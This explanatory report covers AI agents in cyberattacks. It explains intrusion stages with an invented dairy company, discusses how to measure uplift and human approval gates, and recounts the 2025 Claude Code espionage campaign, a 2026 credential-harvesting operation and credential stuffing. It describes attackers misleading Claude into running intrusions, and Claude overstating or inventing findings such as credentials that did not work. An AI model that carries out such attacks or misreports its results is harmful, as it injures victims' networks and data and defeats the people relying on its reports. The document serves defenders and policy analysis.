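# AI in offensive cyber operations: reconnaissance, credential attacks, vulnerability discovery and human oversight

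## How intrusions work and what it means for a person to oversee one

An intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer network. Criminals break into networks to steal data or extort money, and states do it to spy or sabotage. Security firms imitate both, with the owner's consent, to find weak points before attackers do. For decades, any complex intrusion needed a skilled person at the keyboard, who used programs for the repetitive parts. Since 2025, both attackers and security testers have handed some of that person's work to AI agents, which are AI models that are given a goal and tools and choose their own next steps. How much difference agents make, and whether anyone can still supervise them, depends a good deal on what the person at the keyboard used to do.

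### An intrusion at Pellworth Dairies

Pellworth Dairies is an invented company with 400 employees. It has a website where shops order milk, a login page for staff who work from home, a file server, a backup server and a payroll database that only the finance office may open. An attacker wants the payroll records.

Threat analysts mostly describe intrusions using terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK sorts attackers' behaviour into fifteen "tactics", each a goal that an attacker pursues at some point between the first look at a target and the final damage.

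Reconnaissance means finding out which systems, services and accounts a target has, before or during an intrusion. MITRE includes both passive and active methods. For passive reconnaissance, the attacker reads Pellworth's job advertisements, which name the accounting software, and collects staff names from the website. For active reconnaissance, the attacker runs a scanning program that contacts each of the company's internet addresses and lists which machines answer and what software they run. Meanwhile, the attacker rents a server and obtains a list of leaked passwords.

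Now the attacker needs a way in, and can either log in as somebody or break something.

Logging in takes a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, token or key. Password guessing means trying many likely passwords on an account. Credential stuffing means trying username and password pairs that leaked from one service on other services. OWASP's *Credential stuffing*, a page from a software-security foundation, explains that this relies on people reusing passwords. Pellworth's warehouse manager used the same password at work and on a fishing forum whose user database leaked last year. The attacker does not know which of the 400 employees reused a password, and trying them all can cause a burst of failed logins and locked accounts. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020) calls credential stuffing a risky option for this reason. It also recommends requiring a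 second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, which makes a leaked password much less useful.

Credential harvesting means collecting passwords, tokens or keys from systems or people. It can happen before attackers enter a network, such as when a fake email lures an employee into typing a password on a copied login page. It also continues after they enter, because machines inside the network store the credentials of the people and programs that use them.

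A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of one. A flaw can be public knowledge for months before anybody writes an exploit that works. A zero-day is a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker, or has no fix, when an attacker uses it. Pellworth can install the fix for an old flaw in its ordering website, but it can only limit the damage from a zero-day.

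The reused password works, and the attacker logs in as the warehouse manager, whose account shows little besides stock levels. The attacker searches again, now from inside the network, and finds a password for the backup server that a technician left in a shared folder. The attacker uses it to move to that server, which MITRE calls lateral movement. The new account has administrator rights, so the same step also gives the attacker higher permissions ("privilege escalation"). The attacker also sets up a hidden way back in, in case the manager changes the password. The backup server holds a copy of the payroll database. The attacker gathers the records and sends them out of the network, which is called exfiltration, and could then encrypt or destroy the originals.

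The steps on MITRE's list can repeat or happen out of order. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, drew the process as a loop in which the tester returns to discovery with new information after each successful attack. Much of the Pellworth attacker's skill lay in deciding where to go next. The attacker went through the loop twice and would have done so again if the backup server had been a dead end.

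### What ran by itself before language models

Much of this work was automated long before language models could help with it. Scarfone and colleagues describe scanners that map a network, scanners that match the software they find against a database of known flaws, and programs that recover passwords from their stored, scrambled form. BackTrack, a free toolkit of the time, held more than 300 security tools, including fuzzers, which feed malformed input to a piece of software and record what makes it crash. A crash often points to a vulnerability.

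Login testing was also automated. OWASP's *OAT-008 Credential Stuffing* classifies the technique as an automated threat. MITRE records that APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence, used a tool that typically sent over 300 login attempts an hour to each targeted account, for hours or days. In 2016, the American defence research agency DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between programs that handled the whole process of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats the contest as a landmark of automation before language models.

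The work left to people was mostly reading and judgement. According to the 2008 handbook, port scanning was "highly automated but interpretation of the scanned data is not". Vulnerability scanners raised many false alarms, so a person who knew networks and operating systems had to check which flaws were real. The scanners relied on a list of known flaws and graded each one separately, although several minor flaws can together let an attacker in. There were too many combinations for any scanner to work through. People could find new or obscure flaws that the scanners missed, but far more slowly. All this made a full test expensive enough that the handbook said one a year might be sufficient, and attackers faced similar costs.

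They could, however, borrow other people's skill. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, contrasts the hacker group L0pht with "script kiddies". L0pht's members told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim that may have involved bravado but rested on real knowledge. The script kiddies ran attack tools that others had written and understood very little of them. Such tools had begun to let people carry out attacks without much skill well before AI, so the amateurs whom agents now assist already had some ability to attack.

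### What an agent adds

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) is largely an attempt to distinguish *automation* from *autonomy*, which security marketing often uses as synonyms. A scanner follows its script, while an agent can decide which parts of an application look promising, write its own test, run it and interpret the outcome. The paper grades security systems from level 0 (no tools) to level 5 (full autonomy), a scale modeled on the one for self-driving cars, and in mid-2025 it placed most real systems somewhere in the middle.

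Suppose a scanner returns eleven possible flaws in Pellworth's ordering website. A script stops at the list, or tries a stock exploit for each flaw and stops after the last failure. An agent reads the list and drops the entries that do not fit the software version it saw earlier. It tries one of the others, gets an error, infers from the wording that Pellworth has already installed the fix, and turns to the staff login page instead. None of these moves is clever, and a competent tester makes such choices all day, but the tools of 2008 left them to a person, who had to pick the next step, read the result and recover when something failed. Xu and colleagues point out that older software agents relied on predefined rules and adapted poorly. They date the change from 2020 onwards, when researchers began to connect language models to outside information and tools, which turned them into systems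 that act over many steps.

Attackers have used AI more to prepare for intrusions than to carry out the later stages. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Use in the later stages was becoming more common in the second half of that year.

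The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. The median account used 16. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used 30, about as many as dozens of moderately dangerous accounts. It stood out because an agent chained the stages together. Guru and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that ATT&CK had no entry for such chaining. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-enabled techniques among its October additions.

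### Uplift

None of this yet measures how much AI helps. The word for that is uplift: the difference AI makes to what an attacker can do, compared with the same attacker without it. There is a subtraction in the definition:

uplift = result with AI − result without AI

Suppose ten novices each use an AI agent to attack a practice network, and six get in. If four of ten similar novices would have got in with a search engine and the usual free tools, the uplift is two break-ins in ten. Without that second group, nobody can tell whether the agent accounts for all six successes or none. The groups need similar skills and the same amount of time, which researchers usually arrange by assigning people at random. The group without AI should still have scanners and ready-made scripts, because real attackers have them.

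The result a test measures also matters. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Schneier, published on Schneier on Security, argues that an agent needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful. An expert might get into Pellworth with or without an agent, so a test that counts only break-ins would find no uplift. But if the agent lets the same expert attack thirty dairies in a week, the uplift in scale is large.

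Guru and colleagues discuss uplift and report that the share of accounts they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. But every account in the set used Claude, so there is no comparison group to show what attackers could have done without it. They picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score also rates how worrying a case is, not whether the attack would work. The study is good evidence of what attackers ask AI to do, but controlled tests with a comparison group are a better guide to uplift.

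### Approving, watching, or only setting the goal

People decide how much an agent is allowed to do, whatever it is capable of. Suppose Pellworth hires a security tester who uses an agent, and the agent finds the technician's password. If the tester approves each step, the agent reports the password, asks to use it on the backup server, and waits. A point where an agent must stop until a person permits the next step is called an approval gate. If the tester only watches and can intervene, the agent is already logging in while the tester is still reading about the password. If the tester only set the goal, the tester learns what happened from the report the next morning.

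*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the scale more finely, into five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *CAI Fluency* (2025), which deals specifically with security work, distinguishes between an AI partner, which suggests options but leaves the final decision to a human, and an AI agent, which works under "human oversight only". Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to wait for human approval, while a mediocre one can be allowed to act without it. An attack that ran without a person may therefore reflect its operator's choices as much as the model's capability.

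*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of permission for an agent. At the third, the agent works under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or some measure to limit the harm. At the fourth, people set the goal and constraints in advance and no longer supervise the steps, even irreversible ones. Relying on reversibility suits intrusions poorly. An administrator can undo a changed setting, but nobody can undo the copying of a payroll file, and a crashed ordering system loses the morning's orders for good. At the third level, the steps that matter most therefore need either approval or a measure to limit the harm.

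Approval has its own weakness, because the reviewer may not be able to keep up with the agent. An agent that proposes an action every ten seconds makes 360 requests an hour, but a reviewer who needs a minute for each can judge only 60. Either the agent runs at a sixth of its pace, and its user loses most of the speed that made it attractive, or the reviewer starts approving requests without reading them, which provides little oversight.

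### Authorised testing and its written limits

Penetration testing is the long-established practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission. Testers use the same methods as criminals, and often the same tools, so only permission separates a test from a crime, and testers have learned to get it in writing. The scope is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. The rules of engagement are the document that sets out the scope and how the test will be conducted.

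If Pellworth followed the pattern that Scarfone and colleagues recommend, its rules would list the website, the login page and the file server as targets and put the payroll database on an "exclude list". If a hosting company's machines run the website, that company must usually consent in writing too. The rules name the people, the hours, the permitted tools and the addresses from which the test will come, so that Pellworth's staff can tell the test from a real attack. They also set criteria for halting the test and a procedure for resuming it. The test team's leader and Pellworth's senior management both sign the rules, and any departure from them needs specific permission, normally written, from whoever signed or is in command. The handbook warns that a test can still damage systems and that experienced testers cannot remove the risk entirely.

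Human testers have thus worked for years without step-by-step approval. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines these rules as a document that lets the team carry out specified activities "without the need for additional permissions". This is close to the fourth level of allowed autonomy, a goal plus constraints. That much freedom has been tolerable because the handbook also calls for vetted, skilled testers who have read the rules and who take doubtful cases to the client before going further. The technician's password is a doubtful case because the backup server is on neither list. When an agent does the work, someone has to make sure it stops at that point, either through technical limits on what it can reach or by having a person approve the next step.

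### Four possible overseers

The tester is one of four parties who might notice and intervene, and they see quite different things.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who runs the agent | The agent's steps and results, if they keep and read the logs | The agent itself, at any moment |
| Owner of the tested system | Traffic and logins on their own network | Access to that network |
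| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies, on the provider's own service | Single requests, or the whole account |
| Public authority | Reports from victims and companies, usually afterwards | Unlawful conduct, through warnings, orders and prosecutions |

In a crime, the operator is the attacker, who sees everything but has no wish to stop it, so oversight falls to the other three. Anthropic blocks some prohibited requests as they arrive and sends riskier work with legitimate uses through a verification programme for defenders, according to Guru and colleagues. But a provider sees little of the target network, and a criminal's request can look just like one from Pellworth's tester. A provider sees nothing when the attacker runs an open model on their own computer, which is why Schneier on Security expects provider-side controls to delay attackers by a few months at best. That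 forecast may be too pessimistic about the strongest models. Public authorities mostly work at a distance. In mid-2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date within months, and their advice consisted largely of familiar defensive measures.

The oversight gap is the difference between what an agent does and what a responsible person can see, judge and stop in time. Oversight can fail at any of these three steps. Pellworth's administrator might have no record of the login to the backup server. The record might exist but show a valid password and nothing unusual. Or an alarm might go off correctly at 2:10 a.m., while the agent is copying the payroll file, but the administrator might not read it until 9 a.m.

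## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, automated checks at Anthropic flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running code. The company's investigators uncovered a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes the operation was the first documented cyberattack to run largely without human intervention at scale.

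The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did most of the work in between. The published account describes in unusual detail how an attacker can divide an intrusion between a person and an agent, but almost all of it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Choosing the targets

Before Claude did anything, the operators picked organisations to attack, misled the model about their purpose, and built a software framework that passed tasks to Claude, stored the results and started the next task. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the whole system and took a lot of human labour. After that, he said, an operator only had to enter a target and click a button.

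The framework makes it harder to tell how much Claude decided. In one passage, Anthropic describes Claude as the orchestrator, directing other copies of itself. In the next, it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose logic tracked the attack and moved it between phases. An ordinary program can do that tracking and sequencing, so some of what looks like the agent's judgement may have been a fixed sequence that people wrote beforehand. Anthropic has not published enough to show how much.

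### Reconnaissance on several targets at once

Once an operator had entered a target, Claude did the reconnaissance almost alone. It used scanning tools and an automated web browser to list the target's systems, study how users logged in and note possible vulnerabilities. It worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. A session could stop and resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct its progress.

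Claude kept searching inside the networks it entered. In one successful intrusion, it found the internal services, mapped the whole network across several address ranges, and identified the most valuable systems, such as databases. Against other targets, it catalogued hundreds of services. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 techniques for the operation, 11 of which are ways of finding out what a target has, from outside or inside its network.

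The scanning was ordinary, but the agent also did much of the interpreting that a person used to do. Suppose a scan of Pellworth Dairies returns 300 services, including printers, a telephone system, a forgotten test website and the backup server. A person may need an afternoon to go through them and notice that the backup server probably holds a copy of everything else. If an agent does this for Pellworth and nine other dairies at the same time, the operator receives ten short summaries. In a shorter post with the same title as its report, Anthropic says Claude did this work in a fraction of the time a team of human hackers would have needed, but gives no figure.

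An attacker has good reason to leave this phase unattended. Mistakes are reversible, because an operator can drop a misread server later. The target is also unlikely to react, since machines on the public internet are scanned all the time. Searching inside a network is more likely to be noticed, because a warehouse manager's account, for example, does not normally contact hundreds of machines. Claude mostly worked without guidance there too.

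Nobody had to watch the reconnaissance while it ran, but the operators checked the results afterwards. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude reported the systems it had found and started testing them for ways in only after a person had reviewed the list.

### From a vulnerability to a way in

In Anthropic's example of the next phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude scanned the target, found a vulnerability, researched it, wrote an exploit and confirmed that it worked. It then wrote up its findings and stopped. After the operator read them and approved the attack, Claude broke in and began exploring the target from inside.

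This approval gate seems to have come slightly after the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, which is where Anthropic places it. Claude had apparently already tried the exploit on the target's live system to confirm that it worked. The operator approved the break-in but had not approved this first hostile test. In an authorised penetration test, a client who had agreed only to scanning could have objected to such a test, even if the tester had not yet read any data.

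### Credentials, data and records

After a further authorisation, Claude collected credentials from inside the network and tried them on other systems. It worked out which services each credential could access, and with what privileges, without a person telling it where to go next.

Anthropic's overview and detailed account describe the operators' role in this phase slightly differently. In the overview, they authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, while in the detailed account they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". At Pellworth, an agent following the first rule would ask before using the technician's password, whereas one following the second might log in to the backup server without asking and seek approval only when it reached the payroll records.

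Claude had the most freedom when it collected data. In Anthropic's other timed example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in to a database with a stolen credential, extracted account details, identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a hidden account for later use. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. The operator reviewed the findings only after these steps, then approved what the group would finally take.

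By the time anyone approved the data's removal, the hidden account already existed and the data was on what Anthropic calls a "local system". If that machine belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network. MITRE ATT&CK interprets the step as gathering data in one place before sending it out, in which case the approval still determined whether the data left the network.

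Claude also kept records throughout of the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and the progress of each attack. These records let one operator take over from another. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that GTG-1002 later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### How much of the work people did

The two timed examples allow a rough calculation of the human share of elapsed time, which is the person's time divided by the person's and the agent's combined time.

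| Task | Agent's time | Person's time | Person's share, full range | Person's share if short reviews follow short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14.3% | 3.2–4.0% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14.3% | 4.0–5.3% |

People may have accounted for about 1 to 14% of the time, but that range includes unlikely cases, such as a two-minute review of four hours' work. If longer runs took longer to review, people's share was roughly 3 to 5%.

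Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort and Claude the other 80 to 90%. The gap is probably due to the figures counting different things. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described the estimate as a share of tasks in a written statement to Congress in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He wrote that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the tasks, and that people reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. A count of tasks gives a five-minute approval the same weight as a four-hour search for a way in, so people's share of the tasks is higher than their share of the time.

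Anthropic has not used the figure consistently. The figure refers to "tactical work" in the report, the whole campaign in the shorter post, and work that previously required humans in Graham's spoken testimony.

It is also unclear whether any version includes the work of building the framework. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests to Claude, which would contain little evidence of programming that people did elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose the framework took 200 hours to build, and Claude then worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets, with half an hour of human review per target. People would account for about 5% of the hours if the framework is left out and 42% if it is included. The second figure would fall with each new target, because the group only had to build the framework once.

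The time per target matters more to the attacker than any of these percentages. Anthropic estimates that a campaign involves perhaps four to six critical human decisions. If each took as long as the reviews in the timed examples, they would take between eight minutes and two hours in total. An operator who spends five minutes on every two hours of agent work could, in theory, supervise 24 runs at once. Graham's preliminary estimate was lower, with one operator using Claude to do the work of a ten-person team. The lower figure seems plausible because runs do not finish at convenient intervals in practice and somebody has to deal with the agent's mistakes.

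### Invented findings and ordinary tools

Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In two to ten minutes, the operators could read a summary of several hours' work but could hardly verify it. Either they checked the findings at other times, which the examples leave out, or they let some false findings through and discovered the errors later.

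Some false findings are easy to catch. If Claude wrongly reports that a password works on Pellworth's backup server and the operator approves its use, the login fails, which wastes a few seconds and may set off an alarm. But if Claude labels a published price list as confidential, no failed login will reveal the error, so an analyst has to recognise it. An attack with no human involvement at any stage would need another way to catch both kinds of mistake.

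Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that invented results may explain why GTG-1002 succeeded against only a few of its targets. These errors may have contributed, but well-defended organisations also repel human attackers, and nobody has published how often the group breached targets without Claude.

The group also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source programs that penetration testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and focused its own programming on connecting them to Claude. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The case is therefore limited as evidence of sophistication, but it is still bad news for defenders, because other groups could copy the approach without secret tools.

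### An earlier case with more victims

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from a case it had made public three months earlier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and then threatened to publish it. Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The company called this "vibe hacking". Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped during live break-ins, analysed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote the ransom notes.

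In November, Anthropic said that people had been "very much in the loop" in the earlier case, directing the operations, whereas GTG-1002's operators stepped in much less often. But its August report had said that the agent in the earlier case made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. The difference in autonomy may be smaller than the November comparison suggests.

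GTG-1002's campaign was more autonomous than the extortionist's, but it did not bring more victims. GTG-1002 got into a handful of roughly 30 targets, while the extortionist potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. The two cases are hard to compare, because the extortionist attacked whoever turned out to be vulnerable, while the spies went after particular organisations that were probably better defended. "Potentially affected" is also a looser standard than a confirmed intrusion. Still, Anthropic's evidence that autonomy helped GTG-1002 mainly shows that it saved labour.

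### What outside researchers doubted

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of a particular attack, such as the addresses it came from or the files it left behind. Investigators usually include them when they publish an account of an intrusion, and Murray explains that other organisations can search their own systems for them to learn whether they were victims too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques in it. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on another suspected Chinese group that used language models.

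Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Anthropic also notified the affected organisations it had identified. A company like Pellworth, which has no such agreement, would not have received the indicators and could not check for itself whether it had been attacked.

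Publishing the indicators would have done little to settle how autonomous the attack was. They can tie a machine to an intrusion, but they don't show whether a person or an agent chose the next step. To determine that, outsiders would need records of Claude's sessions, or at least a list of the tasks behind the 80 to 90%. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked how often people had to intervene, where the model hallucinated, and which tasks AI sped up compared with standard tools. Anthropic has published nothing that would answer the last question, which is about uplift. The ten-person team figure is an estimate of saved labour with no comparison group.

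Anthropic argues that the pace of the attack proves its autonomy, but the pace proves only that the process was automated. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests to Claude, often several per second. (The shorter post originally said thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.) No person could type that fast, but a script could easily send requests at that rate. Anthropic's better argument is that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which fits an agent sorting stolen files rather than one explaining things to a person.

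The academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that such a campaign had happened. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the story was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed by how much the AI had orchestrated them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure. She argued that linking complex phases without human validation remained difficult, and that existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient.

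Anthropic's own account supports Mitrokotsa on validation, since people reviewed the results before the main transitions. The point about scripts is less convincing, because a script can copy a database but cannot easily identify which of an unfamiliar company's files a spy would want.

The attribution to China is also difficult to check. Anthropic expressed high confidence in it. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was based on technical evidence from the infrastructure the group used, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed national holidays. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. MITRE ATT&CK describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus", but its entry relies almost entirely on Anthropic's report and so does not independently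 confirm the attribution.

Claude could have run all night, so if activity really did follow office hours, with breaks for lunch, the people who started the runs and read the results largely set the campaign's pace.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She told CyberScoop that they may have wanted the publicity to send Washington a message. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that they used Claude because it was among the best models available. That explanation also suited Anthropic, since Graham went on to argue for keeping advanced AI chips out of China. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor that released open-source models, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate such models out of existence. These interests are a good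 reason to want more evidence, but they do not show that Anthropic's account is wrong.

### Whom the approvals served

In an authorised test, an approval gate protects the system's owner, because the tester answers to that owner. GTG-1002 used similar gates, where Claude presented its findings and waited for a person to decide. But the operators wanted the intrusions to succeed, and they used the pauses to discard false findings, choose the most promising way in and select what to steal. Better oversight by the operators would have made the campaign more dangerous. A rule that merely required a "human in the loop" would not have protected the victims, because the campaign already had one.

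The same applies to Claude's records. An honest supervisor would want a complete log of what an agent has done, but in this campaign the log helped the attackers hand over their work.

Anthropic's oversight stopped the group, but it was slow compared with the agent. According to Graham, the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Judging by the timed examples, Claude could find a vulnerability, break in and extract the data from a database in three to ten hours, plus up to half an hour of human review. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but could not recover data it had already taken.

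Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same division of labour has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anyone can now download much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build for itself, which Klein called the hardest part.

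## Credential attacks and the six-hour harvesting operation of 2026

GTG-1002's operators spent much of their effort building the software that connected Claude to their attack tools. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal used AI for much of that work too. With a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions, the attacker planned, built and ran an operation that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) disclosed the case in September.

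In the six-hour operation of 2026, AI agents scanned for vulnerable systems and collected credentials from them. Criminals made money from credential stuffing, which relies on passwords that have already leaked, long before AI agents existed, so it is a useful baseline for judging how much the agents add.

### Six hours in somebody else's cloud

The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then set up the agents there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) gives this order of events and credits the finding to investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The opening line of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the break-in itself to the agents, but the article later describes the attacker compromising the cloud to deploy them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a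 Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* says the six hours began after the break-in.

A person supplied the foothold, the goal (in what ITPro calls a simple prompt) and instructions prepared in advance as playbooks for the agents. The agents then managed the scanning, fixed errors and collected the credentials without an operator. They also disguised where their traffic came from.

Nobody has said how long the playbooks took to write. If the attacker spent a week on them, the first operation took a week and six hours, but a later one that reused them might take only six hours. Nobody has said how long GTG-1002's framework took to build either, although a few pages of instructions are presumably much less work than a custom attack platform.

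The campaign used old techniques. According to the news site CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought it mattered because agents combined existing methods quickly and independently. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, all 13,873 observations of malicious activity also fitted a known category of technique. Scanning programs were fast well before 2026, so the agents probably saved the most time by building the system and repairing it when something broke. The amount of time saved is unknown because there is no record of a similar criminal doing the same job without AI.

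GTG-1002's operators made Claude wait for approval before break-ins, but this attacker seems to have managed without such stops. One reason may be that mistakes do the attacker little harm in mass harvesting. A spy who sets off an alarm at a chosen ministry may lose that target for good, while a thief scanning thousands of systems can move on from failures. Such a thief has little use for approval steps, even to protect the operation.

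The victims had little time to react. A six-hour operation that starts at midnight ends before Pellworth's administrator reads the alarms at nine. The owner of the hijacked cloud account was best placed to notice, since its machines had started scanning outside systems. The other victims would have seen connections from a legitimate company. The chatbot's maker could also have seen the requests if the model ran on the maker's servers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

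Accounts differ on how autonomous the agents were. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use, while CyberInsider reports only that it had seen none that both discovered and exploited zero-days from end to end. The narrower claim fits the six-hour case better, since much of that operation clearly ran by itself. By November, Google was no longer so cautious. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which it published, announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

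### What thieves do with harvested credentials

Google has not said how many of the thousands of credentials worked or what became of them. Another group, TeamPCP, makes money from stolen credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) explains that the group hides credential-stealing programs in free software packages that programmers download. It then sells what it collects or works with gangs that extort the victims.

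Stolen credentials can also stay usable for years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders who entered a company's systems in late 2025 with access keys that had probably first leaked in 2022. A six-hour theft can therefore cause harm for years if the owners don't replace the keys, which they are unlikely to do if they never learn of the theft.

A thief with thousands of credentials still has to find out which ones work and which are worth using. Google found an exposed server running an AI-based reconnaissance system named "Recon". No report has linked it to the six-hour case. According to CyberInsider, its dashboard could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. A simple script can check whether a key works. Telling whether it opens a hospital's backups or a student's abandoned project takes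 some reading, which language models can do quickly. It is unclear how much of Recon's sorting was done by a model.

AI was involved in the credential harvesting itself in two further cases. In the second half of 2025, Google Cloud saw attackers use language models to automate the search for credentials and move from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud account. This took less than 72 hours, though Google describes some of the AI-assisted work only as attempted. Mandiant's *AI Risk and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) describes a software company where a developer's AI coding assistant recommended a package that an attacker had poisoned. Installing it let the attacker steal the developer's access tokens and release a worm into about 100 of the company's internal code repositories, where it gathered more secrets. The developer's login was genuine throughout, so a check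 on who had logged in would have found nothing wrong.

### The arithmetic of credential stuffing

An attacker who already has a list of leaked passwords doesn't need to break into anything. The expected result is a single multiplication:

accounts opened = pairs tried × success rate

Cloudflare, an internet security company, says in its guide to credential stuffing that many estimates put the success rate at about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who tries a million username and password pairs would get into about 1,000 accounts. The 999,000 failures matter little to the attacker because a script makes the attempts.

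Credential stuffing is profitable whenever the value of an opened account, multiplied by the success rate, exceeds the cost of one attempt. Using invented prices, suppose an opened account sells for $5 and the list, computers and internet connections cost $500 altogether. At a success rate of 0.1%, each attempt brings in half a cent on average, so a million attempts bring in $5,000 and leave a profit of $4,500. The attacker can try the same list on another site the next day, again without needing intelligent software.

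### 23andMe without AI

The old method was already doing damage in 2023, when an attacker tried passwords leaked from other sites on the login page of 23andMe, a company that sells DNA tests. The attack ran from April to September, and nobody has reported any use of AI in it. The company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the attacker had got into 0.1% of its customers' accounts, or roughly 14,000.

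The attacker obtained information about some 6.9 million people, or about 490 for every account opened. 23andMe let customers share details with genetic relatives who also used the service, so each opened account exposed information about many other customers. About 5.5 million people had their profiles taken through this feature, and another 1.4 million had family-tree information taken. Strong passwords on their own accounts would not have protected most of these people.

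The 0.1% in this case is a share of all customers, not of login attempts. If the usual success rate of about 0.1% per attempt also applied, 14,000 accounts would have required around 14 million attempts. Over five months, that is about 65 a minute, which a script can easily manage.

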